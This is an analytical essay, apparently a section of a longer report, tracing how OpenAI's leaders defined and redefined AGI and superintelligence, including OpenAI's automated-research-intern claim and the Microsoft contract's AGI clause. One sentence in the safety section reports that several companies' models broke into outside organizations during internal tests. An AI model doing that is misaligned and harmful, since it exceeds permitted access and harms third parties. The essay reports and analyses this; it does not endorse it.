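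There is also reason to doubt that employers would be slow to adopt a system that met the whole Charter definition. Much of the cost of new software is paying people to install it, transfer records, rewrite procedures and train staff. A highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most work could probably do most of this itself. New companies could also start with the system and undercut firms that are still deciding whether to adopt it. Liability, licensing rules and customers who want to deal with a person would still slow adoption, as would a shortage of computing power. Altman told a16z that OpenAI already had more demand than it could serve.

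### The case for slow change

The slow adoption of electricity in American factories, which the economist Paul David described in a 1990 paper, supports Altman's view about speed. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the factories' mechanical power until about 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old layout of shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until the old factory wore out.

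Altman has since offered his own experience as evidence. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected "much more disruption" very soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, with software businesses "up for grabs right away", according to Calcalist. That didn't happen, and he now thought that "the economy just has so much inertia". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* adds that he compared this to people still going to Blockbuster, the video rental chain, after Netflix began mailing DVDs. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said that even people at OpenAI, who have better access to the models than anyone and every reason to use them, get stuck in their ways.

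The Blockbuster comparison supports only a temporary delay, because inertia kept the company going for some years before it went bankrupt in 2010. Altman also told Senra that AI's slow spread was "mostly a product failure", like that of smartphones before the iPhone. If so, a better product could end the delay suddenly, and the electric motor would be a poor guide to how long the delay will last.

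Altman may have had commercial reasons for saying this. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* calls his talk of a smooth, slow transition a camouflaged sales pitch at a time of public hostility to AI. Calcalist reported his remarks alongside OpenAI's results for a quarter with 6.7 billion dollars of revenue and an operating loss of 12.3 billion, though he didn't directly address those figures. But a slow transition would be an odd thing to make up for commercial reasons, because investors in a company that is spending so heavily would presumably rather hear that customers are about to change everything at once.

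### Early evidence on adoption and jobs

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 and about 22 per cent said yes to the same question in July 2026. At that pace, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would be using AI by about 2031. This is only a rough guide, because new technologies seldom spread at a steady rate. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms, and it-daily's *Sam Altman on AI Transformation* puts the share of American adults who use AI chatbots at around 49 per cent. The difference fits Altman's view that much of the inertia comes from how organizations work, although some people must be using chatbots at work without their employer counting it.

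The Census figure is the share of firms that use AI, not the share of work done by AI, so it is not comparable to the adoption column in the table above. A florist who drafts her newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has automated its whole claims department. The share could reach 100 per cent with AI doing very little of the work, or stay at 22 per cent while those firms handed over most of their work to AI.

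Evidence on jobs comes closer to measuring an effect. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen use records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement across the workforce.

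Both findings can be true at once. In the worked example, if the 3 units that the system takes over in its first year all come from a few occupations worth 10 units in total, people in those occupations, perhaps including new programmers, would lose 30% of their work while the national figures hardly moved.

It is harder to say how much of the 19 per cent AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back on junior staff, many of them in the jobs ranked as most exposed to AI. Comparing young workers with older colleagues in the same firm, as the Stanford economists did in the study's first edition, controls for shocks that hit the whole company but not for those that fall mainly on junior programmers.

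Neither source can settle Altman's claim, mainly because both describe the effects of systems that came before anything OpenAI's leaders called AGI. In September 2026, after both sets of figures, Brockman said that the AGI era had begun. Defenders of the claim can say that change has been slow even with very capable models, and critics can say that a 19 per cent gap has opened before AGI has arrived. Two forecasts made at the time of Davos don't settle the claim either, because Altman could accept both and still say that the first two years would be quiet. Ivison, a columnist at GZERO Media, contrasted Altman's optimism with an International Monetary Fund warning that AI could affect 40 per cent of jobs worldwide. Almost all the economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected significant productivity gains in rich countries within five years.

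### Moving the danger to superintelligence

The claim about safety matters most in practice, because OpenAI had tied both its promise to assist a rival and its board's decision-making power to AGI. If the serious dangers arrive only after AGI, those commitments take effect too early, and OpenAI has made no equivalent ones for the later point. At DealBook, Altman gave no test for superintelligence and didn't say who would judge when it had arrived. In October 2025 he told a16z that only models that are "extremely superhuman" probably deserve very careful safety testing, and he didn't say how anyone would recognize one.

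Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* calls this a flip-flop and contrasts the DealBook remark with OpenAI's 2023 statement that AGI itself would bring serious risks, including misuse. That is a little unfair to Altman. The gravest warnings in the 2023 post were already about superintelligence, either a "misaligned superintelligent AGI" or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. At DealBook he said that "a lot of" the concerns come later, which allows for some to come sooner, and he told a16z that he expected "some really bad stuff" to happen because of AI. He also wanted a high threshold for regulation because he thought heavy rules on weaker models would deprive the public of their benefits.

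But AI can develop dangerous abilities before general ones. Altman wrote in October 2023, as quoted by VentureBeat, that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Hacking has turned out to be another example. Gizmodo reported in August 2026 that several companies' models, including two from OpenAI, had broken into outside organizations during internal tests, and nobody had claimed that those models were superintelligent. A rule that applies only to "extremely superhuman" models also has a practical gap, because finding out whether a model has crossed that line requires careful testing of models that might not have.

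## Calling AGI a sloppy and unhelpful term, 2025

While Altman was telling audiences that AGI would arrive with little immediate effect, he also began to complain about the term, and by August 2025 he was saying it wasn't very useful. He hadn't always minded that people disagreed about it. Earlier, at the Technical University of Munich, he said it was "great that the goalposts keep getting moved" because "it makes us work harder", The Decoder reported.

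### From "less useful" to "not a super useful term"

The complaint seems to date from November 2024, when Altman spoke at an AI symposium run by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies technology in finance. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"* describes a clip posted on 20 December. In it he says the term gets less useful as AI approaches AGI, because some people use it for something like o1 and others for true superintelligence. Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*, quotes him at the symposium as saying that OpenAI now tried to use its levels, because asking whether a system is AGI or not "became too coarse as we get closer". Windows Central also quotes the "too coarse" remark, so the clip is probably from the same talk. Both outlets quote his answer without the question. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would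 be doing "truly astonishing cognitive tasks", so he wasn't lowering his expectations.

In the January 2025 Bloomberg interview, Altman called the term "very sloppy" and again pointed to the levels as an alternative. PYMNTS quotes this answer without the question. According to Time, he said in the same interview that AGI would probably be developed during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In a blog post around that time, he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Giving AGI a traditional meaning and a likely arrival date is hard to reconcile with calling the term very sloppy.

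In February 2025, Altman wrote, unprompted, in his essay *Three Observations* that AGI is a "weakly defined term". He then defined it as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields", and used the term about nine more times, for example to forecast that AGI would be "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". In a footnote, he said he didn't intend to reinterpret the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and admitted that the footnote seemed silly.

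This February wording is easier to satisfy than the Charter definition. It requires human-level rather than better-than-human performance, in "many" fields rather than in most economically valuable work, and it doesn't require autonomy. In the same essay, Altman imagines a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but that needs "lots of human supervision and direction". He then imagines such agents in every field of knowledge work. Together they would arguably be AGI in the February sense, but they would fail the Charter's test because a system that needs that much supervision isn't "highly autonomous".

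Altman said at a conference held by the data company Snowflake that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", according to AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025). He said that people define it differently and that "the same person often will define it differently", as he had done himself.

Altman's best-known criticism of the term came in August 2025, the week OpenAI released GPT-5. When the interviewer on CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, he replied, "I think it's not a super useful term." Sun reports that he went on to say that definitions vary, and that defining AGI as AI that does "a significant amount of the work in the world" is a problem because work keeps changing. He concluded that "it doesn't really matter" and that what counted was a "continuing exponential of model capability" that people would rely on for more and more things.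 He still expected AI to make breakthroughs in mathematics and science within two years.

### Do his reasons hold up?

Altman is right that people use the word differently. Goldman traces the disagreement back to the earliest uses. The physicist Mark Gubrud, writing in 1997, meant systems that could stand in for human intelligence in industrial or military operations. A few years later, Peter Voss and others who popularized the term meant a system that could learn to do any cognitive task that a competent human can, which raises the question of who counts as competent.

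People already disagreed about AGI in 2018, and OpenAI responded by defining the term in its Charter. Speakers can avoid misunderstandings by saying whose definition they are using. OpenAI instead added to the confusion with its 2023 definition and Altman's February 2025 wording. Windows Central reports that Altman told the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025 that "we never defined that". He was right if "we" meant the whole field, which had never agreed on a definition, but wrong if he meant OpenAI, whose definition was still in its Charter.

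Helen Toner, who sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, made a better version of his argument in 2026. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was nowhere near any of them, the term was useful for indicating a general direction. But AI has become very good at some things while remaining poor at others, so it can meet one definition years before the next. If it had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. By 2026 serious people had claimed on at least three occasions that AGI was here, while others put it a decade or more away.

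Her account explains why the word should get less useful as AI approaches AGI, which Altman only asserts. She has little reason to do him favours, so her agreement counts for more than agreement from OpenAI's staff or investors would. She thinks the word stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was plainly general but below human level in most ways.

Altman's complaint about work is partly fair as a criticism of the Charter definition, which doesn't specify which year's work to count. Suppose employers pay 100 units a year for work, and an AI outperforms people at 60 units' worth of it. Over the next ten years, competition from the AI cuts the price of that work to 6 units. People still earn 40 units for the rest, and employers spend the 54 they have saved on new kinds of work that the AI can't do. The AI would then outperform people at 6 per cent of work by value, down from 60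 per cent, so it would stop counting as AGI even though it had not become any worse.

Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports that Altman has made a similar point. He suggests that farmers would struggle to see many modern jobs as work, and that people may feel the same about the jobs that come after AGI.

The fault is easy to fix, however. Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because shoppers keep changing what they buy, and they handle it by specifying a basket of goods and a date. OpenAI could have written "work that people were paid for in 2018". About a month after the CNBC interview, it did something like this with GDPval, which uses a fixed set of tasks. The fault also matters less the sooner AGI arrives. Farming took generations to shrink to a small share of employment in rich countries, but Altman was forecasting AGI within about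 four years, and the list of paid jobs would probably change only a little in that time.

The definition he criticized on CNBC, "a significant amount of the work in the world", was weaker and much vaguer than the one in OpenAI's Charter. One could say that tractors and spreadsheets already meet it. The Charter requires systems that are highly autonomous and better than people at most valuable work, which rules out tractors. He may have been paraphrasing from memory on live television.

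He also argued that levels of progress are more informative than a yes-or-no answer. They are, just as a person's exact age is more informative than whether she is an adult. But some decisions need a yes or no, which is why electoral law sets a voting age. The board's power to decide that OpenAI had reached AGI and the company's promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI both required such a decision. Using levels doesn't remove that need, because whether a system has reached Level 3 is also a yes-or-no question, and OpenAI's scale had no tests for deciding it.

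By August 2025 Altman had moved on from levels to describing progress as an exponential, which is even harder to pin down because he didn't say what quantity was growing.

### GPT-5 and learning after release

In the same week that Altman called the term not very useful, he used it to say what GPT-5 lacked. Windows Central's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* quotes him at a press briefing before the launch as saying that the model was "generally intelligent" but that, as most people at OpenAI define AGI, it was "still missing something quite important, or many things quite important". He said one big omission was that it doesn't continuously learn from new things it finds after release, "which is something that to me feels like AGI". *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports the same reservation and Altman's description of GPT-5 as "a significant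 step along the path to AGI".

Developers train a model like GPT-5 by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they stop adjusting them before release. The model can use a document pasted into a conversation, and ChatGPT can save notes about a user and look them up later, but neither changes the weights. A new bookkeeper who makes a mistake with a client's expenses in January should make it less often by March, but GPT-5 would keep making the same kind of mistake unless someone had put the correction where it could read it.

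Someone could turn this into a test by giving a system 200 tax returns from one firm, correcting its errors as it goes, and comparing its work on the first twenty and the last twenty. Altman's wording doesn't settle whether taking good notes counts as learning, so the tester would have to decide. A system with excellent notes might do as well as one whose weights change.

The Charter defines AGI by results, not by how a system achieves them, and doesn't mention continual learning. OpenAI could retrain a model every night on the previous day's corrections, and the model might then outperform people at most paid work without learning by itself. A system could also learn constantly and still be bad at accounting. But people learn much of what they know about a job by doing it, and a system that couldn't would probably struggle to work alone for months. Continual learning therefore helps identify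 what GPT-5 lacked, though it is a poor substitute for the Charter definition.

Other definitions of AGI already included learning. Morris and colleagues had counted the ability to learn new skills as part of generality in 2023, and Toner lists a definition by François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, based on acquiring new skills efficiently. But OpenAI had not previously given this as its reason for saying that a model wasn't AGI, and by then it needed a reason. Windows Central reported that the publicity for GPT-5 likened it to a whole team of experts with doctorates. If the comparison was accurate, GPT-5 could tackle complex problems at human level in many fields, which is close to how Altman had defined AGI six months earlier. Adding a condition let him praise the model that highly and still say it fell short.

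However, he qualified this with "to me" and never presented continual learning as an official test. Others outside the company agreed with him about GPT-5. Goldman reports that Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, thought the model was impressive but nowhere near AGI, and that he found it lacked continuous learning, among other things.

### Confusion or convenience

Many people outside OpenAI think the concept itself is at fault, including Toner and Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the digital health company Lirio. Symons told Goldman that the term had never been useful and that its promoters drew resources away from practical applications. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, also disliked the term and preferred "powerful AI", which he thought could arrive by 2027. His view is useful evidence because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave him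 no reason to avoid the word. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called AGI overhyped, which is a criticism of forecasts rather than of the term.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman's remark was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation while it kept building more powerful models, and that it had nothing to do with scientific humility. He compared Altman to a cocaine dealer who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. He thinks it is smarter for companies like OpenAI to "just talk about AGI in private with their investors".

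This is weak as a claim about the law because the main rules don't depend on the word. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, whatever the developer calls it. Tegmark's claim is more convincing about politics. Legislators may be more likely to act if a company says it expects to build AGI within four years than if it says capability will keep growing exponentially, which may leave them unsure what to act on. But Altman had also written in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its aim to superintelligence, which is odd if he was trying not to alarm legislators.

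OpenAI had commercial reasons both to promote the term AGI and to play it down. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CNBC that it "drives funding", and in Sun's report he calls it a distraction that people promote when they need to raise astonishing sums. If he is right, OpenAI gave up a fundraising advantage by playing it down, though Tegmark would reply that investors were still hearing about AGI in private. OpenAI had a reason to cool expectations in August 2025, when many users found GPT-5 disappointing. Goldman thinks the launch was among the biggest factors in the industry's retreat from AGI talk. The launch may explain why Altman was so blunt on CNBC, but he had been complaining about the term for about nine months by then.

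OpenAI's statements to investors would help distinguish these explanations. If the company thought the concept was confused, it should have dropped the word from its pitches and internal plans as well as from interviews. If it kept the word there while Altman dismissed it in public, Tegmark would look right. The pitches are private, but if OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to publish a prospectus and could be sued over misleading statements in it. The prospectus's use of "AGI" would therefore be better evidence than any interview.

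Someone who gives up a term because it is vague ought to want a more precise one. Toner suggests specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that is as adaptable as a human worker. On CNBC, Altman offered only exponential progress, with no milestones. That does not prove he was avoiding scrutiny, since people rarely propose definitions in morning television interviews. But he had more room in *Three Observations*, and the definition he gave there was looser than the one OpenAI already had.

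The term is confusing enough that Altman could have believed everything he said about the confusion. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI never fixed its own definition, which lacked a base year and a way to measure autonomy. A company that wanted a usable threshold could have added both. For most of 2025, OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over a contract in which a clearer threshold might have left one of them much worse off.

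## Superintelligence and dated research goals become the stated aim, 2025

In 2025, Altman called AGI a sloppy and unhelpful term and said OpenAI had two aims beyond it. One was superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability, which he and his colleagues described differently from one interview to the next. The other was to automate OpenAI's own research by set dates.

### "Reflections" and the turn beyond AGI

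OpenAI had talked about superintelligence before 2025. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a list of AI forecasts, records that in May 2023 OpenAI said it might be achievable within ten years. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Chris Morris, Fortune, 2024) reported a similar forecast from an essay that Altman published that September. If "a few thousand" means two or three thousand, the date falls between March 2030 and December 2032. Altman wrote only that this was possible, so the forecast could not be proved wrong.

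In *Reflections*, a January 2025 essay marking the second birthday of ChatGPT, Altman (2025) wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. He then said that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but he didn't claim it had done so. He gave no date for superintelligence and didn't explain its "true sense", but he said it would speed up science far beyond what people could manage alone. VentureBeat (2025) took OpenAI's 2023 definition of AGI, AI systems generally smarter than humans, and described superintelligence as systems even smarter than that, without specifying how much smarter.

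Two weeks later Altman told his followers on social media to lower their expectations. According to Fortune (2025), some AI fans had read teasers from OpenAI's staff, and a post by an AI writer, as signs that the company had secretly built AGI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, also urged caution. Fortune mistakenly attributed the "few thousand days" forecast to the January essay. Altman's two messages were consistent, since OpenAI could know how to build AGI without having built it. But the fans' guess was understandable, because they had just read that OpenAI was moving on from AGI.

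### "The takeoff has started"

In June, Altman (2025) began *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, and "takeoff" means a period in which AI progress speeds itself up. Altman wrote that humanity was close to building "digital superintelligence" and that OpenAI was "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

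He argued that researchers were already using AI to build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve their successors, which improve theirs in turn. He conceded that it wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. Kahn (2025) reported in *Past the event horizon?* that people on social media hotly debated the claim, but Kahn thought new research supported it.

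The argument supports a weaker claim than the opening line makes. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a tool that helps to make the next tool is not enough for a takeoff. The gain also depends on how much of the work AI speeds up. Altman cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times as productive. If AI makes a researcher three times as fast at 60 per cent of her job and doesn't help with the rest, a job that took 100 hours takes 60, so she is 1.67 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, and she would be only 2.5 times as fast. For a takeoff, AI has to keep taking over the parts of the job that it can't yet do.

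Altman also wrote that 2025 had brought agents that do "real cognitive work". He predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems that can "figure out novel insights", and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. These claims are easier to check than anything in "Reflections" because they have dates, but the descriptions are vague. Robots that weld cars in factories, for example, have done tasks in the real world since the 1960s. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year*, called the essay a classic example of Altman promoting AGI and saying OpenAI was close to it while "simultaneously downplaying its arrival".

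OpenAI continued to talk about AGI after this. In October, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* opened with a question about what united the company's many announcements. Altman said it was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if these were three names for much the same thing.

### Two goals with dates

On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its new corporate structure, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki presented the company's research plans in a livestream (OpenAI, 2025). Pachocki said that the term AGI perhaps "understates" the possible change, and that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. He measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that models can do. He estimated that current models had reached about five hours, because they matched the best competitors at the International Olympiad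 in Informatics, a programming contest.

Pachocki then shared internal goals, a step he called unusual. OpenAI wanted to have, by September 2026, "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a lot of computing power and meaningfully speed up its researchers. It wanted to have, by March 2028, a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously.

Later in the livestream, a viewer asked when AGI would happen. Pachocki expected people to look back on these years as the transition. He said OpenAI had once thought of AGI as a single point in time but had found the change more continuous. Altman added that the term had become "hugely overloaded", and that aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and defining what that means, was much more useful than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

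The Information called Pachocki's prediction "very specific", and by the industry's standards it was. But Altman and Pachocki had described the dates as goals, so missing them would not make their statements false. Pachocki warned that they "may be quite wrong" about the dates. Altman said that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before", and called both meeting and missing the new ones plausible. An outsider could check whether OpenAI met the goals, but not whether Altman had been right to call them plausible.

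TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) objected that an AI research intern would be useless until AI was 100 per cent accurate, because people would have to check everything. That standard is far too high. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and she can check an agent's attempt in one. If the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and she redoes the failures herself, she spends an average of 3.4 hours per task. She would save time at any success rate above about 17 per cent, as long as her checks caught every failure.

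### How OpenAI judged the research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first deadline. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it wrote that "according to our measurements" it now had an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The September 2026 definition differs slightly from the goal Pachocki announced in October 2025. He said that the interns would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers, while the definition concerns the kind of task a system can do. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had reported the "few days" standard in March 2026, so OpenAI didn't invent it after seeing the results. But Heaven described an "autonomous" intern, and by September the system worked under human direction. The new definition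 also doesn't include a success rate, so a system that completed one three-day task in twenty could arguably meet it.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its researchers used agents. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. The research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

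The success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. However, it left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If 45 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 15 clearly failed and 40 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 75 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent. Tasks with clear outcomes, such as fixing a program that crashes, may also be easier for agents than tasks such as deciding whether an experiment was worth running.

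People had also intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Those hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would take, not how long the agent ran. Pachocki's estimate of five hours from the year before falls in the same range, but he based it on contest problems, which, unlike most research tasks, have exact instructions and answers that a computer can mark. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure for tasks of a few days, the length named in its definition.

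None of this disproves OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows human direction. OpenAI also acknowledged that its measurements were preliminary, that its researchers had gained computing power and that people still set the research priorities. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

It is harder to tell whether the agents met Pachocki's original standard. OpenAI wrote that the findings were "consistent with" an impression, shared by many of its staff, that the tools were meaningfully speeding up research. It also expected overall progress to be slower than one might infer from its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate would become the bottlenecks. The same limit applies in the example of the researcher who can never be more than 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's claim therefore looks reasonable under the 2026 definition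 but unproven under the 2025 one.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the result and graded itself. OpenAI had obvious reasons to give itself a passing grade. But it also published the figure for human interventions, which a company that only wanted good publicity could have left out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) relied on OpenAI for that figure.

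### "Okay, fine, we built AGIs"

Altman went further in December 2025, when he recorded an interview for the Big Technology Podcast. The host introduced it in Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, on 18 December. Altman complained that nobody had defined AGI and proposed, as quoted by Windows Central, that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, though it would in the long term. He went on, "okay, fine, we built AGIs", and described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought AGI had arrived.

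He was proposing how people should use a word, not formally declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf. His complaint undermined the proposal, because without a definition nobody can tell whether "we built AGIs" is true. In the quoted remarks he didn't claim that any OpenAI system met the Charter definition, or that the company had solved the continual learning problem he had raised about GPT-5. A week before the interview came out, OpenAI's anniversary post *Ten years* (2025) still described "the path toward AGI".

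*Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* (Hiner, 2025) quotes Altman dismissing AGI as "very under-defined". He then offered what he called a candidate definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify when it could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or the scientist in charge of a very large lab. He joined the three jobs with "or", so it isn't clear whether a system must be best at one of them or all of them.

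The comparison with a person who has AI depends on which AI she has. If she has the same system, she can always take its advice, so the system can be better than her only if her own decisions make things worse on balance. Something like this happened in chess. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but eventually the human partner had little to add. If the person has a weaker AI, the definition is easier to meet, but the standard will keep rising as her AI improves.

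The presidency is the hardest of the three jobs to test. The Constitution reserves it for natural-born citizens aged at least 35, so an AI could only advise or take part in simulations. A country also has one president at a time and can't rerun a term with a different one. Voters also disagree about what a good president should achieve, so testers would have to choose between their goals before scoring the test.

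Running a company is easier to score because profits and share prices are public, but luck affects them heavily. Suppose a company's annual return varies by about 30 percentage points for reasons unrelated to its boss, and an AI chief executive adds 5 points a year. To tell that advantage from chance with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 288 company-years under AI bosses and as many under human bosses with AI assistance, or 58 companies of each kind for five years. This would establish only that the AI beat the average boss in the trial, while Altman's definition requires it to beat the best.

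The laboratory job could be tested sooner. Sponsors could give two labs equal budgets and the same research problems, let an AI direct one and an eminent scientist with AI tools direct the other, and ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing which lab produced them. The sponsors would need to repeat this with many scientists and problems, but in some fields the test could produce useful results within a year or two.

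### Are the new targets clearer than AGI was?

The December definition was at least the fourth description of superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders had given in five months. Altman gave one in August on video journalist Cleo Abram's podcast (transcript in Huge Conversations, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next*, 2025). In September he gave a different one to the German newspaper Die Welt, quoted in Fortune (2025). Pachocki gave his in the October livestream.

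| Date | Speaker | What would count as superintelligence | Whom the AI must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Altman | Better at AI research than OpenAI's whole research team, and better at running OpenAI than he is | One team and one chief executive |
| September 2025 | Altman | Scientific discoveries that humans can't make on their own | People without AI |
| October 2025 | Pachocki | "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes" | Everyone |
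| December 2025 | Altman | Better at being president, running a major company or leading a very large lab | Any person, even one assisted by AI |

These versions differ in substance. The September version might already have been met in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The computer checked nearly two thousand cases, more than anyone could realistically have done by hand, but nobody would call it superintelligent. Altman presumably meant discoveries that need more than fast checking, though he didn't say so.

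Pachocki's definition of superintelligence overlaps with AGI. He said in the same livestream that AI had already surpassed people on "multiple axes", and superintelligence would require surpassing them on "a large number" of axes, which he didn't list. A system that met the Charter definition of AGI, by outperforming people at most economically valuable work, might already be superintelligent in his sense. The August definition is the easiest to test because it specifies which people the AI has to outperform. OpenAI could let the system choose the experiments for half of its research computing, let its researchers choose for the other half, and compare the results after a year.

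The term "superintelligence" is therefore no clearer than "AGI" was, and in one respect it is less clear. The Charter definition of AGI has been public and unchanged for years, so critics can hold OpenAI to its wording. The company has no equivalent text for superintelligence, though it has begun to base policy on the idea. In April 2026 OpenAI released a policy blueprint on superintelligence, seven months before Altman and Brockman's essay on capability thresholds. By July 2026 Altman was already thinking beyond superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer he had thought about "what is the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

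The dated research goals are clearer than AGI was, mainly because they have deadlines. The intern goal forced OpenAI to publish a result within a year, with figures that outsiders could criticise, which the Charter definition had not done in eight years. But no commitment depends on the goals, whereas the AGI clause and the promise to assist a rival depended on AGI, so OpenAI can judge loosely whether it has met them. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) looked like OpenAI's "new AGI", and he noticed that the company hadn't spelled out the abbreviation. It wrote of "aligned, full RSI" without explaining what would count as full.

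The description of the March 2028 goal has already begun to change. In October 2025 Pachocki wanted a fully automated researcher that would deliver projects autonomously, and in March 2026, according to Heaven, he imagined "a whole research lab in a data center". In September 2026 OpenAI described an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki said that day he hoped the industry would slow down, so closer supervision may simply be prudent. But it also makes the goal easier to meet, as "under human direction" did for the intern goal.

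OpenAI could prevent that by deciding on the test now. Outside researchers could choose twenty open questions in machine learning in January 2028 and give them to the system, which would have until 31 March to answer them without human intervention. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each report would compare the system's reports with those of OpenAI's staff on the same questions. OpenAI would have to say in advance how many of the twenty comparisons the system must win.

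## The Microsoft contract that gave the word legal force, 2019 to 2026

From July 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft included an AGI clause that would limit Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. No known contract depended on whether OpenAI met its deadlines for an automated research intern or researcher.

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreements three times. They published summaries of the 2019, October 2025 and April 2026 versions, but outsiders know the 2023 version only from leaked documents.

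### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that building a product was the obvious way to pay for more computing power, but would change the company's focus. It would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Brockman, who wrote the announcement, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that it did so to fund its work on AGI.

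Microsoft's licence let it use technology that OpenAI still owned, but only technology that came before AGI. If OpenAI's board declared a system AGI, that system would be excluded from Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) licences and, according to OpenAI's web page as quoted by VentureBeat, from "other commercial terms with Microsoft".

Under that wording, if Microsoft had licensed four OpenAI models and the board had then declared the fifth to be AGI, Microsoft would have lost the fifth and kept the other four. Willison describes a harsher rule, under which Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become "null and void". The practical difference may have been small, since customers would soon have lost interest in the older models.

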